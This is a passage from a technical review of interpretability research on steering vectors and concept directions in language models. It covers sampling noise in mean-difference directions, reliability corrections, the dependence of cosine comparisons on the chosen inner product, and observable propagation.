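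The new vectors had lengths of about 20, compared with 7 for the original, and some stopped working when Jacob G-W shortened them to 7. This fits the limit of 1/√n, but a single shared direction with a linear effect does not fully explain the results. If each vector contained the same small amount of a "code" direction, their average would contain that amount too, and should work. But the average of the first 20 vectors left the model answering normally. Averages did produce code once Jacob G-W scaled them up to the original length. The model's response therefore depends on the length of the whole added vector, not just on its component along one direction.

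Searches starting from vectors for less common behaviours, such as answering as an alien species, also seemed to give about 800 working vectors. This suggests that the number of working vectors depends more on the model and the search than on the concept. It also weakens one explanation Jacob G-W considered, that the model stores common concepts such as code many times. The alternative is that the search finds changes to the activations that the model would not normally make but that happen to produce the right behaviour. The vectors' unusual length is some evidence for this, although the search did not penalise length.

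Optimisation can also produce different vectors when its objective doesn't require them to differ. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), a learned vector made a model treat a codename such as "City 12345" as a real place such as London. A simpler vector, the average activation for "London" minus the average activation for the codename, also worked well at early layers, but its cosine with the learned vector was very low. Learned vectors from training runs with different random seeds also had low cosines with each other. At least some of the distance between the learned and simple vectors may therefore come from the random start of the optimisation rather than from a stable difference between the two methods.

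### Making models mention a hint

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared optimised vectors with mean differences more directly. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option C. Models often choose the suggested answer without mentioning the hint in their written reasoning. The researchers tried to use steering to make them mention it more often.

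They built vectors in four ways:

- the mean difference between the model's own responses that mentioned the hint and those that did not
- the mean difference between template responses that mentioned the hint and template responses that ignored it
- a vector optimised to make responses mentioning the particular hint more likely
- a vector optimised to make one fixed sentence more likely, in which the model resolves to consider any hints

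The optimised vectors follow a method by Jacob Dunefsky and Arman Cohan, who showed in 2025 that gradient descent can find a steering vector from one training example. A single example only loosely constrains a vector with thousands of coordinates, so there is little reason to expect the result to match a mean difference.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the vectors' directions on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using the hint about the professor. The last column shows how much steering with the mean difference from the model's own responses changed the share of responses that mentioned the hint.

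| Model | Cosine of the two mean differences | Cosine of the two optimised vectors | Largest absolute cosine between an optimised vector and a mean difference | Change in share mentioning the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.03 | +0.02 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | −0.01 | 0.23 | 0.04 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.03 | +0.06 |

Optimised vectors and mean differences were about as close to perpendicular as random vectors would be. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that similar behaviour does not imply a shared direction. But the vectors hardly changed behaviour on these questions. Even for the largest model, the 90% confidence interval for the change was +0.06 ± 0.09, which includes zero. The disagreement between the two mean differences in the smaller models is weak evidence for the same reason, since two vectors that do almost nothing will have similar effects whatever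 their directions.

Steering clearly worked in a different test, with the largest model on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Each of the four vectors raised the share of responses mentioning the hint by 0.24 to 0.28. For the mean difference, the share rose from 0.62 to 0.89. Nguyen and colleagues did not report cosines between the four methods for MMLU, so the perpendicularity and the strong effects come from different experiments. The mean differences from the two datasets had a cosine of 0.78 with each other, so the optimised vectors were probably nearly perpendicular to the mean difference on MMLU as well.

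Even if the directions were perpendicular, the four equal effects could partly reflect a ceiling. All the vectors had the same length, so extra length can't explain the equality. But tripling the strength of the mean difference, from 2.5 to 7.5, left its effect at +0.28. If the effect had already reached its maximum at 2.5, a better direction might not have produced a larger one.

The experiments also did not test random vectors of the same length, which would have shown whether any disturbance makes the model mention the hint more. Steering made 29% of all responses start mentioning the hint and only 3% stop, which counts against that possibility because an undirected disturbance should have produced a more even split. On GPQA, however, the figures were 22% and 16%, which looks much more like an undirected disturbance.

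### Nine directions for risk-taking

The studies so far measured one outcome at a time, so they could not show whether perpendicular vectors with similar effects on that outcome differ in their other effects. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) measured both models' behavior and their self-reports. They built a risk-taking direction in nine ways, grouped into four families, and tested the resulting directions in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

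The behavioural tests were two games in which a player gains more by turning over more cards or pumping up a balloon further, but risks losing the gains. The self-reports came from a personality questionnaire and a questionnaire about risky activities. The table gives median effects in multiples of the standard deviation for random directions. Kocielnik and colleagues counted an effect as real only if it exceeded 3.5 standard deviations.

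| Family | Source of the direction | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Orders or intentions to take or avoid risks in a particular game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| Own choices | The model's own riskier and more cautious decisions | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk dispositions | Descriptions of people who like or avoid risk | 0.7 | 6.6 |
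| Personality profiles | Personality descriptions that do not mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Kocielnik and colleagues found that directions derived from a model's own choices made it take more risks but hardly changed how it described itself, while directions derived from descriptions of people changed its self-description but hardly affected its risk-taking. The two groups were nearly perpendicular in every model. Directions within a group were closer together, with an average absolute cosine 0.41 higher than between groups. The comparisons were made only within the same layer because each direction rotates with depth.

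These results do not fit the claim that unrelated directions serve equally well, because most of the nine directions affect different things despite sharing a label. When Kocielnik and colleagues combined a behaviour vector with a self-report vector, the model's behaviour and self-reports usually moved the same way. When they reversed the self-report vector, the two moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, up from 8.5%, so the model could describe itself as cautious while taking more risks.

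Behaviour is a better test of the third view, because two nearly perpendicular families of directions both affected it. But their effects were far from equal, at 6.2 and 42.1. The weaker family, the task-instruction vectors, also depended largely on wording. Kocielnik and colleagues made twelve directions for superficial features, and removing all twelve from these vectors left only 32% of the vectors' effect on behaviour. One of the twelve came from instructions to turn over many cards or few, with no mention of risk. That direction alone changed behaviour in the card game about one and a half times as much as the direction built from the order to take maximum risks.

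The own-choice directions kept 74% of their effect after the same removal, but they did not capture a general willingness to take risks either. A direction from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other game, so it may encode something as specific as how many cards to turn over.

### Separate vectors and shared processing

Perpendicular vectors can act through the same later computation. In the two-number example, (0, 1) acts directly on the second coordinate, while (1, 0) affects the output only because the next layer copies the first coordinate into the second. Removing the (0, 1) component from (1, 0) changes nothing, since the vectors are perpendicular, but ablating the second coordinate after the copying eliminates the entire effect of (1, 0).

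Kocielnik and colleagues ran both kinds of test. In one, they removed one family's directions from another family's steering vector before adding that vector to the model. In the other, they removed the directions from the model's activations at every layer and token. The table shows how much of the steering effect remained when they removed families with the same kind of effect, one at a time.

| Steering family and outcome | After removal from the vector | After removal from the activations |
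|---|---|---|
| Task instructions, behaviour | 92% | 61% |
| Own choices, behaviour | 92% | 40% |
| Risk dispositions, self-reports | 72% | 38% |
| Personality profiles, self-reports | 76% | 32% |

For behaviour, the two families' vectors had little in common when Kocielnik and colleagues added them, but much of each family's effect depended on directions that the other family also used later. Removing one group's directions from the other group's vectors also had little effect. The task-instruction and own-choice vectors kept 97% and 92% of their effect on behaviour when they removed the families that affected self-reports.

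The self-report vectors were less independent than removing one family at a time suggests. Removing all the other self-report families together left risk dispositions with 7% of their effect and personality profiles with 33%. A vector can therefore seem separate from each of the others in pairwise comparisons and still lie mostly within the space they span together.

Self-report vectors can share processing without sharing a concept of risk. To answer any questionnaire, the model has to turn a judgment into a rating, and every self-report vector may rely on that step. When Kocielnik and colleagues ablated the twelve superficial directions from the activations, the vectors lost essentially all of their effect on self-reports, whereas ablating twelve random directions left 99% of the effect. But ablating the superficial directions also changed the unsteered model's answers, so the loss may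 come from damage to the process of answering.

### What would distinguish the explanations

Two vectors that both work can have a low cosine even if the concept does not have many equivalent directions. The vectors may differ at first and converge in a later layer, or they may carry different content that happens to affect the same measure. Sampling noise can also lower a cosine, but it is unlikely to cause strongly negative values between well-estimated vectors. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, mean-difference vectors computed from 100 contrast pairs usually had a cosine above 0.9 with a vector computed from 500.

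Before choosing among these explanations, researchers need to show that the vectors are equally effective. That means comparing text steered with each vector to unsteered text and to text steered with random vectors, at several strengths below the point where the effect levels off. None of the studies above does all of this for perpendicular vectors in a single setting.

Convergence is fairly easy to test. For each of two vectors, a researcher can subtract the unsteered activations from the steered ones at every later layer, then compute the cosine between the two changes. If their effects converge, the cosine should rise well before the output. Jacob G-W's vectors can't be used to test this, because the search required them to produce similar activations at layer 16. Vectors from methods that don't use later layers would provide a fairer test.

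If the vectors carry different content, their effects should differ on other tasks, as they did for risk-taking. Mixing the vectors can also help test this. Suppose two perpendicular vectors of equal length raise the same score equally, and the effect is linear. Their sum, scaled back to that length, should raise the score 1.41 times as much as either one alone. If the two vectors differ in content, the mixture should also combine their separate side effects.

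Jacob G-W proposed testing the code vectors further by letting the model write code without steering and checking whether its activations extend unusually far along any of them. A mean difference passes this test on its own training texts by construction, but an optimised vector might not. An optimised vector that failed could still be useful for steering, but there would be little reason to call it another of the model's own directions for code.

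## How much of the disagreement is sampling noise

Two methods can't be expected to agree with each other better than each agrees with itself when rerun on new texts. If their directions have a cosine of 0.6, the methods may really disagree, or each may only reach about 0.6 when compared with itself. Some disagreement, such as that between the discriminant and the mean difference, would remain even with unlimited data. The rest is sampling noise, and researchers can estimate its size.

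### Noise in the mean difference

Suppose two researchers each compute a mean difference from their own n texts with the concept and n texts without it. Their results are

a = Δμ + e₁ and b = Δμ + e₂

where Δμ is the mean difference that unlimited texts would give, and e₁ and e₂ are sampling errors. The average of n activations has a total variance of tr(Σ)/n, where tr(Σ) is the sum of the within-class variances over all dimensions. A mean difference contains two such averages, so the squared length of each error is 2 tr(Σ)/n on average. Because the errors come from separate texts, they add nothing on average to the product a · b, which stays at |Δμ|². But they do make a and b longer. Dividing the product by the lengths gives

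expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + s/n), with s = 2 tr(Σ) / |Δμ|²

The quantity s is the number of texts per class needed for two samples to give directions with a cosine of about 0.5. A cosine of 0.9 takes 9s texts per class, and 0.99 takes 99s.

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, derived the same formula in different notation and tested it. In simulations with 64 to 4,096 dimensions, the formula was wrong by at most 0.0015. Varshney then split 256 harmful requests and 256 harmless instructions into halves and compared the directions from the two halves at six layers of a small Qwen model. The cosines ranged from 0.979 to 0.994, all within 0.0008 of the formula. Real activations vary more in some dimensions than in others, but this hardly matters because the formula uses only the total variance. These results imply that s was between 0.8 and 2.8.

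A small sample tends to overestimate s, because sampling errors also lengthen the measured mean difference and make the concept look easier to separate than it is. In one of Varshney's simulations, with 256 texts per class and 2,048 dimensions, the true distance between the class averages was half a standard deviation, but the measured distance was about four. Subtracting 2 tr(Σ)/n from the squared measured distance brought the estimate down to 0.44.

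### A check on 1,036 concepts

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger test. The researchers had language models write 1,000 stories for each side of 1,036 contrasts, such as comforting and tormenting, and computed mean differences in models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. With 8 stories per side, two separately computed directions had a typical cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. A cosine of 0.43, the middle of that range, implies that s is about 10.6, and we can use this value to predict the cosines for larger samples.

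| Stories per side | How the samples were drawn | Measured cosine | Predicted with s = 10.6 | Predicted with s = 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Each side separately | 0.39–0.47 | 0.43 (fitted) | 0.74 |
| 128 | Each side separately | 0.91–0.93 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 250 | In matched pairs | 0.988–0.990 | 0.959 | 0.989 |
| 500 | In matched pairs | 0.994–0.995 | 0.979 | 0.994 |

The prediction for 128 stories is accurate, but the directions from 250 and 500 stories agree better than predicted, probably because the larger samples were made up of matched pairs. The language models had written the stories in pairs, with the same characters and setting on both sides of a contrast. Scherbakov and colleagues kept these pairs together in the larger samples but drew the two sides separately in the smaller ones. Whatever the setting adds to both activations in a pair cancels in the difference, which leaves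 less noise.

The same value of s, about 2.8, fits both of the larger samples, which supports the explanation and suggests that matching removed roughly three quarters of the noise variance. If so, 8 matched pairs would have given a cosine of about 0.74 instead of 0.43.

The noise also varies between concepts. Truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal, and egoism versus altruism were among the slowest 5% of contrasts to settle in every model. Contrasts settled more slowly when the stories on the two sides used similar words, plausibly because similar texts should have a shorter mean difference and therefore a larger s in the formula. A sample that is big enough for formality may be too small for truthfulness, one of the concepts researchers study most.

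### Detection with an unsettled direction

Scherbakov and colleagues' directions separated new stories with a typical AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 when computed from only 8 stories per side. With 128 stories, the AUROC was 0.985 to 0.997. Good detection is therefore not evidence that a direction would stay much the same if it were computed from more stories.

This is possible because each estimate is closer to the true mean difference than to another estimate. If two estimates have a cosine of r with each other, each has a cosine of about √r with the true direction. For r = 0.43, √r is 0.66, so the two estimates are 65 degrees apart but each is only 49 degrees from the true direction. Projecting the texts onto either estimate keeps about two thirds of the distance between the class averages, which can be enough to classify most texts.

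Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, found more extreme cases. They used pairs of messages about the same topic, one pleased and one annoyed, in English, Hausa and Yoruba. For each of four models, they chose a layer using ten topics and measured split-half agreement on fifteen others. They kept all the messages about a topic in the same half, so the halves could not agree merely because they shared topics. The table gives the ranges of agreement across the four models, measured with the activation at the last token.

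| Language | Split-half agreement of the mean difference | Accuracy of a probe at the same layer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.74–0.87 | 97–100% |
| Hausa | 0.59–0.76 | 77–87% |
| Yoruba | 0.10–0.40 | 63–74% |

The probes beat chance (50%) in all three languages. The least stable probe, for the smallest Gemma model on Yoruba text, was right 62.5% of the time, but its split-half agreement was only 0.10. If the noise formula holds there, raising the agreement to 0.9 would take about 80 times as many topics, or roughly 600 in each half.

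Said and colleagues divided the topics in different ways, and the order of the languages was the same in all 77 complete comparisons. The individual values were much less stable. For Yoruba in the same Gemma model, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.28. Yoruba words break into more tokens than English ones, but the study can't show whether this causes the lower agreement, because the languages also differ in other ways, such as how much of each was in the models' training data.

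### Noise in probe directions

Said and colleagues also compared the mean difference with the weights of logistic regression probes fitted to the same halves. The mean difference had the higher split-half agreement in all 23 comparisons, and in 17 of them the confidence interval for the gap excluded zero. For the smallest Gemma model reading English, the agreement was 0.86 for the mean difference and 0.52 for the probe weights.

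A likely reason is that a probe's weights depend on the spread of the activations as well as their averages, and about 30 pairs of messages contain little information about spread in thousands of dimensions. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the mean difference, because Said and colleagues chose the layers where it was most stable and tried only one penalty on the probe's weights.

More data should make probes less noisy too. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied directions that separate a fixed set of concept examples from N random examples. They proved that the variance from the choice of random examples falls as 1/N for logistic regression, support vector machines and the mean difference. Their result does not cover noise from the concept examples, which are usually harder to collect.

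Some more elaborate methods are also fairly stable. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds steering vectors from the features of a sparse autoencoder. In Gemma-2-2B, the average cosine between vectors from two separate draws of examples was 0.90 for one behaviour and 0.97 for the other, even though the draws selected noticeably different connections between features.

### Correcting a cosine for noise

Split-half agreement makes a direction look less reliable than it is, because each half contains only half of the texts. If the full dataset has n texts per class, the split-half agreement is r = 1/(1 + 2s/n), while two full-sized datasets would give 1/(1 + s/n). Eliminating s/n gives the full-sample reliability:

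g(r) = 2r / (1 + r)

Charles Spearman and William Brown each published this correction in 1910, in work on psychological measurement. It converts a split-half agreement of 0.5 into a reliability of 0.67.

Now suppose that methods A and B have independent errors. The errors lengthen both vectors but add nothing on average to their product, so

measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(g(r₁) g(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two methods' split-half agreements. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the same relation for correlations between noisy measurements. The square root is the cosine to expect if both methods aim at exactly the same direction, so it can replace 1 as the reference.

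If two methods have split-half agreements of 0.70 and 0.50, their reliabilities are 0.82 and 0.67, and the reference is √(0.82 × 0.67) = 0.74. A measured cosine of 0.60 between their directions then corresponds to a true cosine of 0.60/0.74 = 0.81. Noise explains much of the disagreement, but the directions would still be about 36 degrees apart with unlimited data.

The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate how noisy two methods would have to be for noise to explain a published cosine. In GPT-2 small, the sentiment directions found by DAS and k-means had a cosine of 0.73. If both methods were estimating the same direction with independent errors, split-half agreements of about 0.57 would produce that cosine. Agreements that low are quite possible with a few dozen adjectives.

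Noise is a less convincing explanation for the gap between detecting and steering. In Sadeghi and Becker's family of directions, those at the detecting end had cosines of at most 0.46 with the mean difference. If the mean difference had no noise, a detecting direction would need a split-half agreement of only 0.12 for noise alone to lower the cosine even to 0.46. Probes were that unstable in Yoruba with about 30 pairs of messages, but Sadeghi and Becker used hundreds of questions and 2,000 reviews.

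The correction is not useful when the split-half agreement is close to zero. In the least stable Yoruba case, the confidence interval for that agreement ran from −0.10 to 0.30. An agreement of 0.30 gives a reliability of 0.46, 0.10 gives 0.18, and a negative value gives no usable reliability. Dividing by such an uncertain number can produce almost any estimate of the true cosine, including impossible values above 1.

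### Errors that methods share

Researchers usually fit all their methods to the same texts, so the errors are not independent. If the texts with the concept happen to be more formal than those without it, every method's direction may lean toward formality. The methods will then agree more closely than they would if each were fit to separate texts. If two methods have equivalent formulas, their directions have a cosine of 1 however noisy they are. Directions from different layers also share errors when they come from the same texts.

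Two of the studies show how large this effect can be. Said and colleagues translated their Hausa and Yoruba messages into English and back, then compared the directions from the original and translated messages. The cosine between the two directions exceeded the reference in all 15 comparisons. In one Hausa comparison, for example, the cosine was 0.93 and the reference was 0.86. The translated messages were not a new sample, because they were made from the original ones.

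Varshney compared refusal directions in a model before and after reducing the precision of its weights, using the same prompts both times. With 8-bit weights, the two directions had a cosine of 0.9999, although the split-half agreement in either version was only about 0.98. With 4-bit weights, the cosine was 0.965. This was below the 4-bit model's split-half agreement of 0.980, and the gap was more than twice the variation between splits. Noise therefore can't easily explain the change, even though a cosine of 0.965 would normally be considered excellent agreement.

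One remedy is to fit method A to one half of the texts and method B to the other, and average the cosine over many splits. The errors in the two directions then come from separate texts. The reference for the average cosine is √(r₁r₂), without the function g, because each direction uses only half of the data. The two halves should not share topics, authors or speakers.

Two halves of one dataset can share a bias that another dataset lacks. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) had two language models write texts for six concepts from identical instructions. They then computed mean-difference directions from each model's texts in a reward model, which scores answers by predicting how much people will like them. Directions from two halves of the same model's texts had cosines of 0.85 to 0.99. Between directions from different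 models' texts, the cosine was 0.95 for creativity, 0.76 for confidence and −0.25 for repetition, although both sets of repetition texts looked correct on inspection.

Scherbakov and colleagues found a smaller effect with their more varied stories. Directions computed from two different writers' stories had a typical cosine of about 0.87, compared with more than 0.99 for two halves of the full collection. Two studies with excellent split-half agreement may therefore still disagree because of who or what wrote their texts.

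### Other concepts as a baseline

Sampling noise sets the highest cosine one can expect. The lowest cosine that counts as agreement is usually set by comparison with random vectors. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), for example, uses a threshold of three standard deviations of the cosine between random vectors, which is only 0.047 with 4,096 dimensions.

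Almost any two directions computed from text can pass such a test, because they tend to share features that have little to do with either concept. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, computed directions for 136 mathematical concepts by subtracting the average activation on a single comparison set of texts. The directions for different concepts had an average cosine of 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model and the comparison set. Most of this similarity came from a component that all the concepts shared, which reflected mathematical writing in general. Subtracting the average over all the concepts instead brought the typical cosine to about zero.

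In the first setting, a cosine of 0.8 between two methods' directions for "group" would be weak evidence that either method had found the concept of a group. A better test is whether method A's direction for "group" is closer to method B's direction for "group" than to B's directions for other mathematical concepts.

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Kuli computed mean differences between emotional and neutral speech for four emotions in Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. The recordings came from ten speakers, and Kuli measured agreement by comparing the directions computed from five speakers with those from the other five.

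The directions for angry speech from the two groups of speakers had a cosine of 0.65, about 40 times the chance level for random vectors with 4,096 dimensions. But the directions for angry and surprised speech had a cosine of 0.60. For happy speech, the cosine was 0.60 between the two groups and 0.59 with surprised speech. Only sad speech had a clearly distinct direction, with a cosine between the two groups 0.58 higher than its cosine with any other emotion.

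The steering results followed the same pattern. When Kuli steered toward anger while keeping the words fixed, a separate emotion classifier gave the speech an average probability of 0.33 for happy and 0.18 for angry. Steering toward surprise also made the speech sound mostly happy. Steering toward sadness worked, with a probability of 0.65 for sad. The model represented the difference between angry and surprised speech, since a probe could tell them apart with 88% accuracy at the layer where their directions were similar, but the mean differences from neutral speech mostly captured what the lively emotions had in common.

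When Kuli used all ten speakers for every emotion instead of separating them, about a third of the apparent cosine similarity between different emotions came from the shared voices.

A direction can repeat almost perfectly because it represents something other than the intended concept. To check for this, Said and colleagues compared the sentiment direction with a length direction, which separates message pairs with more words than the median from pairs with fewer. In AfroLlama, one of their four models, the sentiment direction at layer 2 had a split-half agreement of 0.94 when computed from activations averaged over all tokens of the Yoruba messages. The absolute value of its cosine with the length direction was 0.997.

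The supposed sentiment direction in AfroLlama was almost purely a length direction, probably because the pleased and annoyed messages differed in length. Choosing the layer with the highest split-half agreement would have selected this direction. Said and colleagues accepted only layers where the overlap with length was below 0.15, and no layer of AfroLlama met that limit for these messages.

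## How the choice of similarity measure changes the answer

In the two-number example, a change of units can raise the cosine between the discriminant and the mean difference from 0.47 to 1, though more data would not. Dividing the first coordinate of every activation by 4, its standard deviation within each class, changes the within-class covariance from diag(16, 1) to the identity matrix and the mean difference from (4, 1) to (1, 1). When the covariance is the identity, the discriminant equals the mean difference, so it is also (1, 1), and the cosine is 1.

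If the within-class covariance has an inverse, this rescaling, known as whitening, makes every member of the family w(λ), from the discriminant to the mean difference, point in the same direction. In the example, the first principal component also points in that direction after whitening. A cosine of 1 after whitening therefore follows from algebra and is not evidence about the model.

Changing the units can also lower the cosine between the discriminant and the mean difference. If we multiply the first coordinate by 10 instead, the cosine falls to 0.05.

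### Scoring rules and displacements

The disagreement was partly an effect of the units, but not entirely. A probe is a rule for scoring activations, while a steering vector is a displacement, so they need different conversions when the coordinates change, just as they do when researchers move them between models. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give the conversions for any change of coordinates h → Ah with an invertible matrix A:

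displacement: v → Av

probe: w → (A⁻¹)ᵀw

Under these rules, the product w · v, which is how much steering along v raises the probe's score, stays the same. In the example it is 0.25 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 2 in the original units, 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 after whitening, and 0.025 × 40 + 1 × 1 = 2 after the tenfold stretch. The lengths of w and v change, so the cosine in this example can take any value above 0 and up to 1. In general, the cosine keeps its sign, and it stays at zero if it starts there.

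The two methods do differ when a researcher adds the probe's weights to an activation. The weights (0.25, 1) are then a displacement, so whitening turns them into (0.06, 1) rather than (1, 1), and their cosine with the whitened mean difference is 0.75. No invertible change of coordinates makes two non-parallel displacements parallel, so adding the probe's weights and adding the mean difference are different interventions in any units. Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the two steer differently therefore still holds, but the low cosine does not show that the methods give conflicting accounts of how the model represents the concept.

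Yao and colleagues prove that converting probes to displacements in a way that works in every coordinate system requires extra information, such as an inner product (a rule for multiplying vectors that defines lengths and angles). Haufe's identity uses the covariance of the activations as this extra information.

### Where the model leaves the coordinates open

Inside an attention head, the angles between key vectors can change without changing what the model computes. The head compares a query vector from one token with key vectors from others, and only the dot products of queries and keys matter. Doubling the first coordinate of every query and halving that of every key leaves those products unchanged. But the perpendicular keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), which have a cosine of −0.6. Yao and colleagues discuss a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according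 to their cosines. This method could discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function.

Fewer transformations of the residual stream leave the model's output unchanged. Most models normalise the length of an activation before each block, so an arbitrary stretch would change the output even if the weights were adjusted to compensate. Adjusting the weights can compensate for a rotation, and rotations preserve cosines, so the ordinary cosine is well defined there. It may still give weight to differences that hardly affect the later layers.

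In Gemma, for example, Sadeghi and Becker report that the mean difference contains a large component that neither detects the concept nor steers the model, and that lowers its cosine with every other direction. For truthfulness at λ = 100τ, they calculated from the cosine that the steering effect would be 58% of the mean difference's, but they measured 103%.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues proposed choosing the inner product so that angles reflect meaning. They start with concepts that can vary independently, which they call causally separable. Gender and language are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They call an inner product causal if it makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular.

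The directions come from the model's output vectors, which score the last activation for each word in the vocabulary. Park and colleagues average the differences between the output vectors of word pairs and scale the result to length 1 under the new inner product. To find that inner product, they assume that the values of two separable concepts are statistically independent for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary. The assumption leaves a family of possibilities, and they use the simplest:

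⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀK⁻¹v

Here K is the covariance of the output vectors over the vocabulary. Every token counts equally, so a rare word fragment has as much weight as "the".

In a toy vocabulary, the output vectors are (0, 0) for "king", (1, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for "roi" and (2, 1) for "reine". The gender difference is g = (1, 0) and the language difference is l = (1, 1), so their ordinary cosine is 0.71. The covariance matrix of the four vectors is K = [[0.5, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]], and its inverse is K⁻¹ = [[4, −4], [−4, 8]]. Then K⁻¹l = (0, 4) and gᵀK⁻¹l = 0, so the two concepts are perpendicular under the causal inner product.

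The same matrix converts a vector used to score activations into one that can be added to them. Adding g to the last activation raises the score of "queen" relative to "king" by 1, but it also raises "roi" relative to "king" by 1, so it changes the language as well as the gender. Adding K⁻¹g = (4, −4) raises "queen" relative to "king" and "reine" relative to "roi" by 4 each, and leaves "roi" relative to "king" unchanged. This is how Park and colleagues connect probes with steering vectors. In their experiments with LLaMA-2, directions built from word pairs worked as both, and the choice of inner product made a substantial difference.

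However, perpendicularity is weak evidence that this inner product captures meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that it appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. One reason is that K⁻¹ whitens the output vectors, spreading them evenly over thousands of dimensions, so the difference vectors of almost any two unrelated word pairs are nearly perpendicular. A more demanding test is whether steering one concept leaves the others unchanged, as in the toy vocabulary.

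The method is limited to the last layer and to concepts that single words can express. Kiho Park and colleagues later predicted particular right angles in hierarchies of categories. Gangloff applied their estimator to mathematical structures (a field is a kind of ring, for example) and did not find these right angles. However, many of the structures have names of several tokens, and the vectors came from whole texts. For activations inside the model, *How to track your tangent space* (2026) reports a preliminary study of two alternatives. One uses the covariance of the activations, and the other, the Fisher metric, measures a displacement by how much it changes the model's output probabilities.

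### Observable propagation and the coupling coefficient

A cosine ignores length, which matters when the question is how strongly two of a model's behaviours are linked. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) addressed this with a method called observable propagation, which finds directions from the model's weights with almost no data. An observable is a weighted sum of output scores, such as the score of "she" minus the score of "he". The method works backwards from it:

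1. Subtract the output vector for "he" from the one for "she".
2. For each attention head on the chosen path through the model, multiply the result by the transpose of the matrix that determines what the head copies.
3. At a feedforward block, take the gradient at a typical activation.

The result is a scoring rule y, whose product with an activation estimates how much that activation contributes to the observable along the path. The method treats each head's attention pattern as fixed. It can also ignore the normalisation steps, because the directions computed with and without them had cosine similarities of at least 0.998.

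For two scoring rules, the coupling coefficient is

C(y₁, y₂) = (y₁ · y₂) / |y₁|²

If activations of a fixed length are equally likely to point in any direction, the coefficient is the average score on y₂ among activations that score 1 on y₁. For y₁ = (2, 0), the coefficient is 1.5 both for y₂ = (3, 0) and for y₂ = (3, 4). With y₂ = (3, 0), the second score is exactly 1.5 times the first for every activation, and the cosine is 1. With y₂ = (3, 4), the second score is 1.5 times the first only on average, and the cosine of 0.6 reflects how far individual activations can depart from that average.

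Dunefsky and Cohan tested the coefficient on GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, using the observables "she" minus "he" and "her" minus "him". They scored about a million tokens of ordinary text on both directions and fitted a line predicting the second score from the first.

| Attention head | Cosine | Coupling coefficient | Slope of the fitted line | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
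| Layer 17, head 14 | 0.988 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Layer 15, head 13 | 0.982 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Layer 13, head 11 | 0.935 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

The coefficient predicted the slopes well even though real activations are not spread evenly across all directions. This is a fairly easy test, because two nearly parallel directions give similar scores unless the activations vary unusually widely along the small difference between them.

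They then tested whether the model uses gender to predict occupations. The new observable added the scores of "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" and subtracted those of "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor". Its direction, computed along a path through heads in layers 6 and 9, had a cosine of 0.966 with the pronoun direction. Both calculations use those heads' matrices, which could make the directions similar even for unrelated observables. Sending an unrelated observable through the same heads would test this. Scores on the occupation direction provide separate evidence. On 600 prompts containing gendered names, the name's score explained 88% of the variance in the model's preference between the two groups of jobs. In ordinary text, the highest-scoring tokens were mostly female names, and the lowest-scoring included "husband" and "brother".

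Dunefsky and Cohan also compared observable propagation with trained directions. The first two rows give the share of variance in the model's output that each direction's scores explain, and the last row gives the AUROC for telling C code from Python.

| Task | Observable propagation | Regression probe | Mean difference | Training data for the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She" or "he" | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.899 | 60 prompts |
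| Democrat or Republican | 0.427 | 0.295 | 0.061 | 60 prompts |
| C or Python | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.905 | 50 pieces of code |

The first two tasks favour observable propagation because it starts from the output that the scores have to predict. The mean difference only describes how two groups of texts differ, so its poor result for political parties is not evidence that it would steer badly.

### Shared components, signs and averages

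Some routine decisions change a cosine as much as the choice of inner product does. The first is what to subtract from the vectors. Gangloff's vectors for mathematical concepts were similar until centring, which subtracts the average over all the concepts, removed what they shared. Other corrections reduced the similarity much less, if at all. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, vectors built by comparison with general mathematical texts had an average cosine of 0.73. Removing the direction for mathematics as a whole lowered it only to 0.63, and removing the ten largest principal components raised it to 0.78.

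The component that centring removes has its own effect on the model. When Gangloff steered strongly with uncentred vectors, 94% of the words the model wrote were connectives such as "So" and "Therefore".

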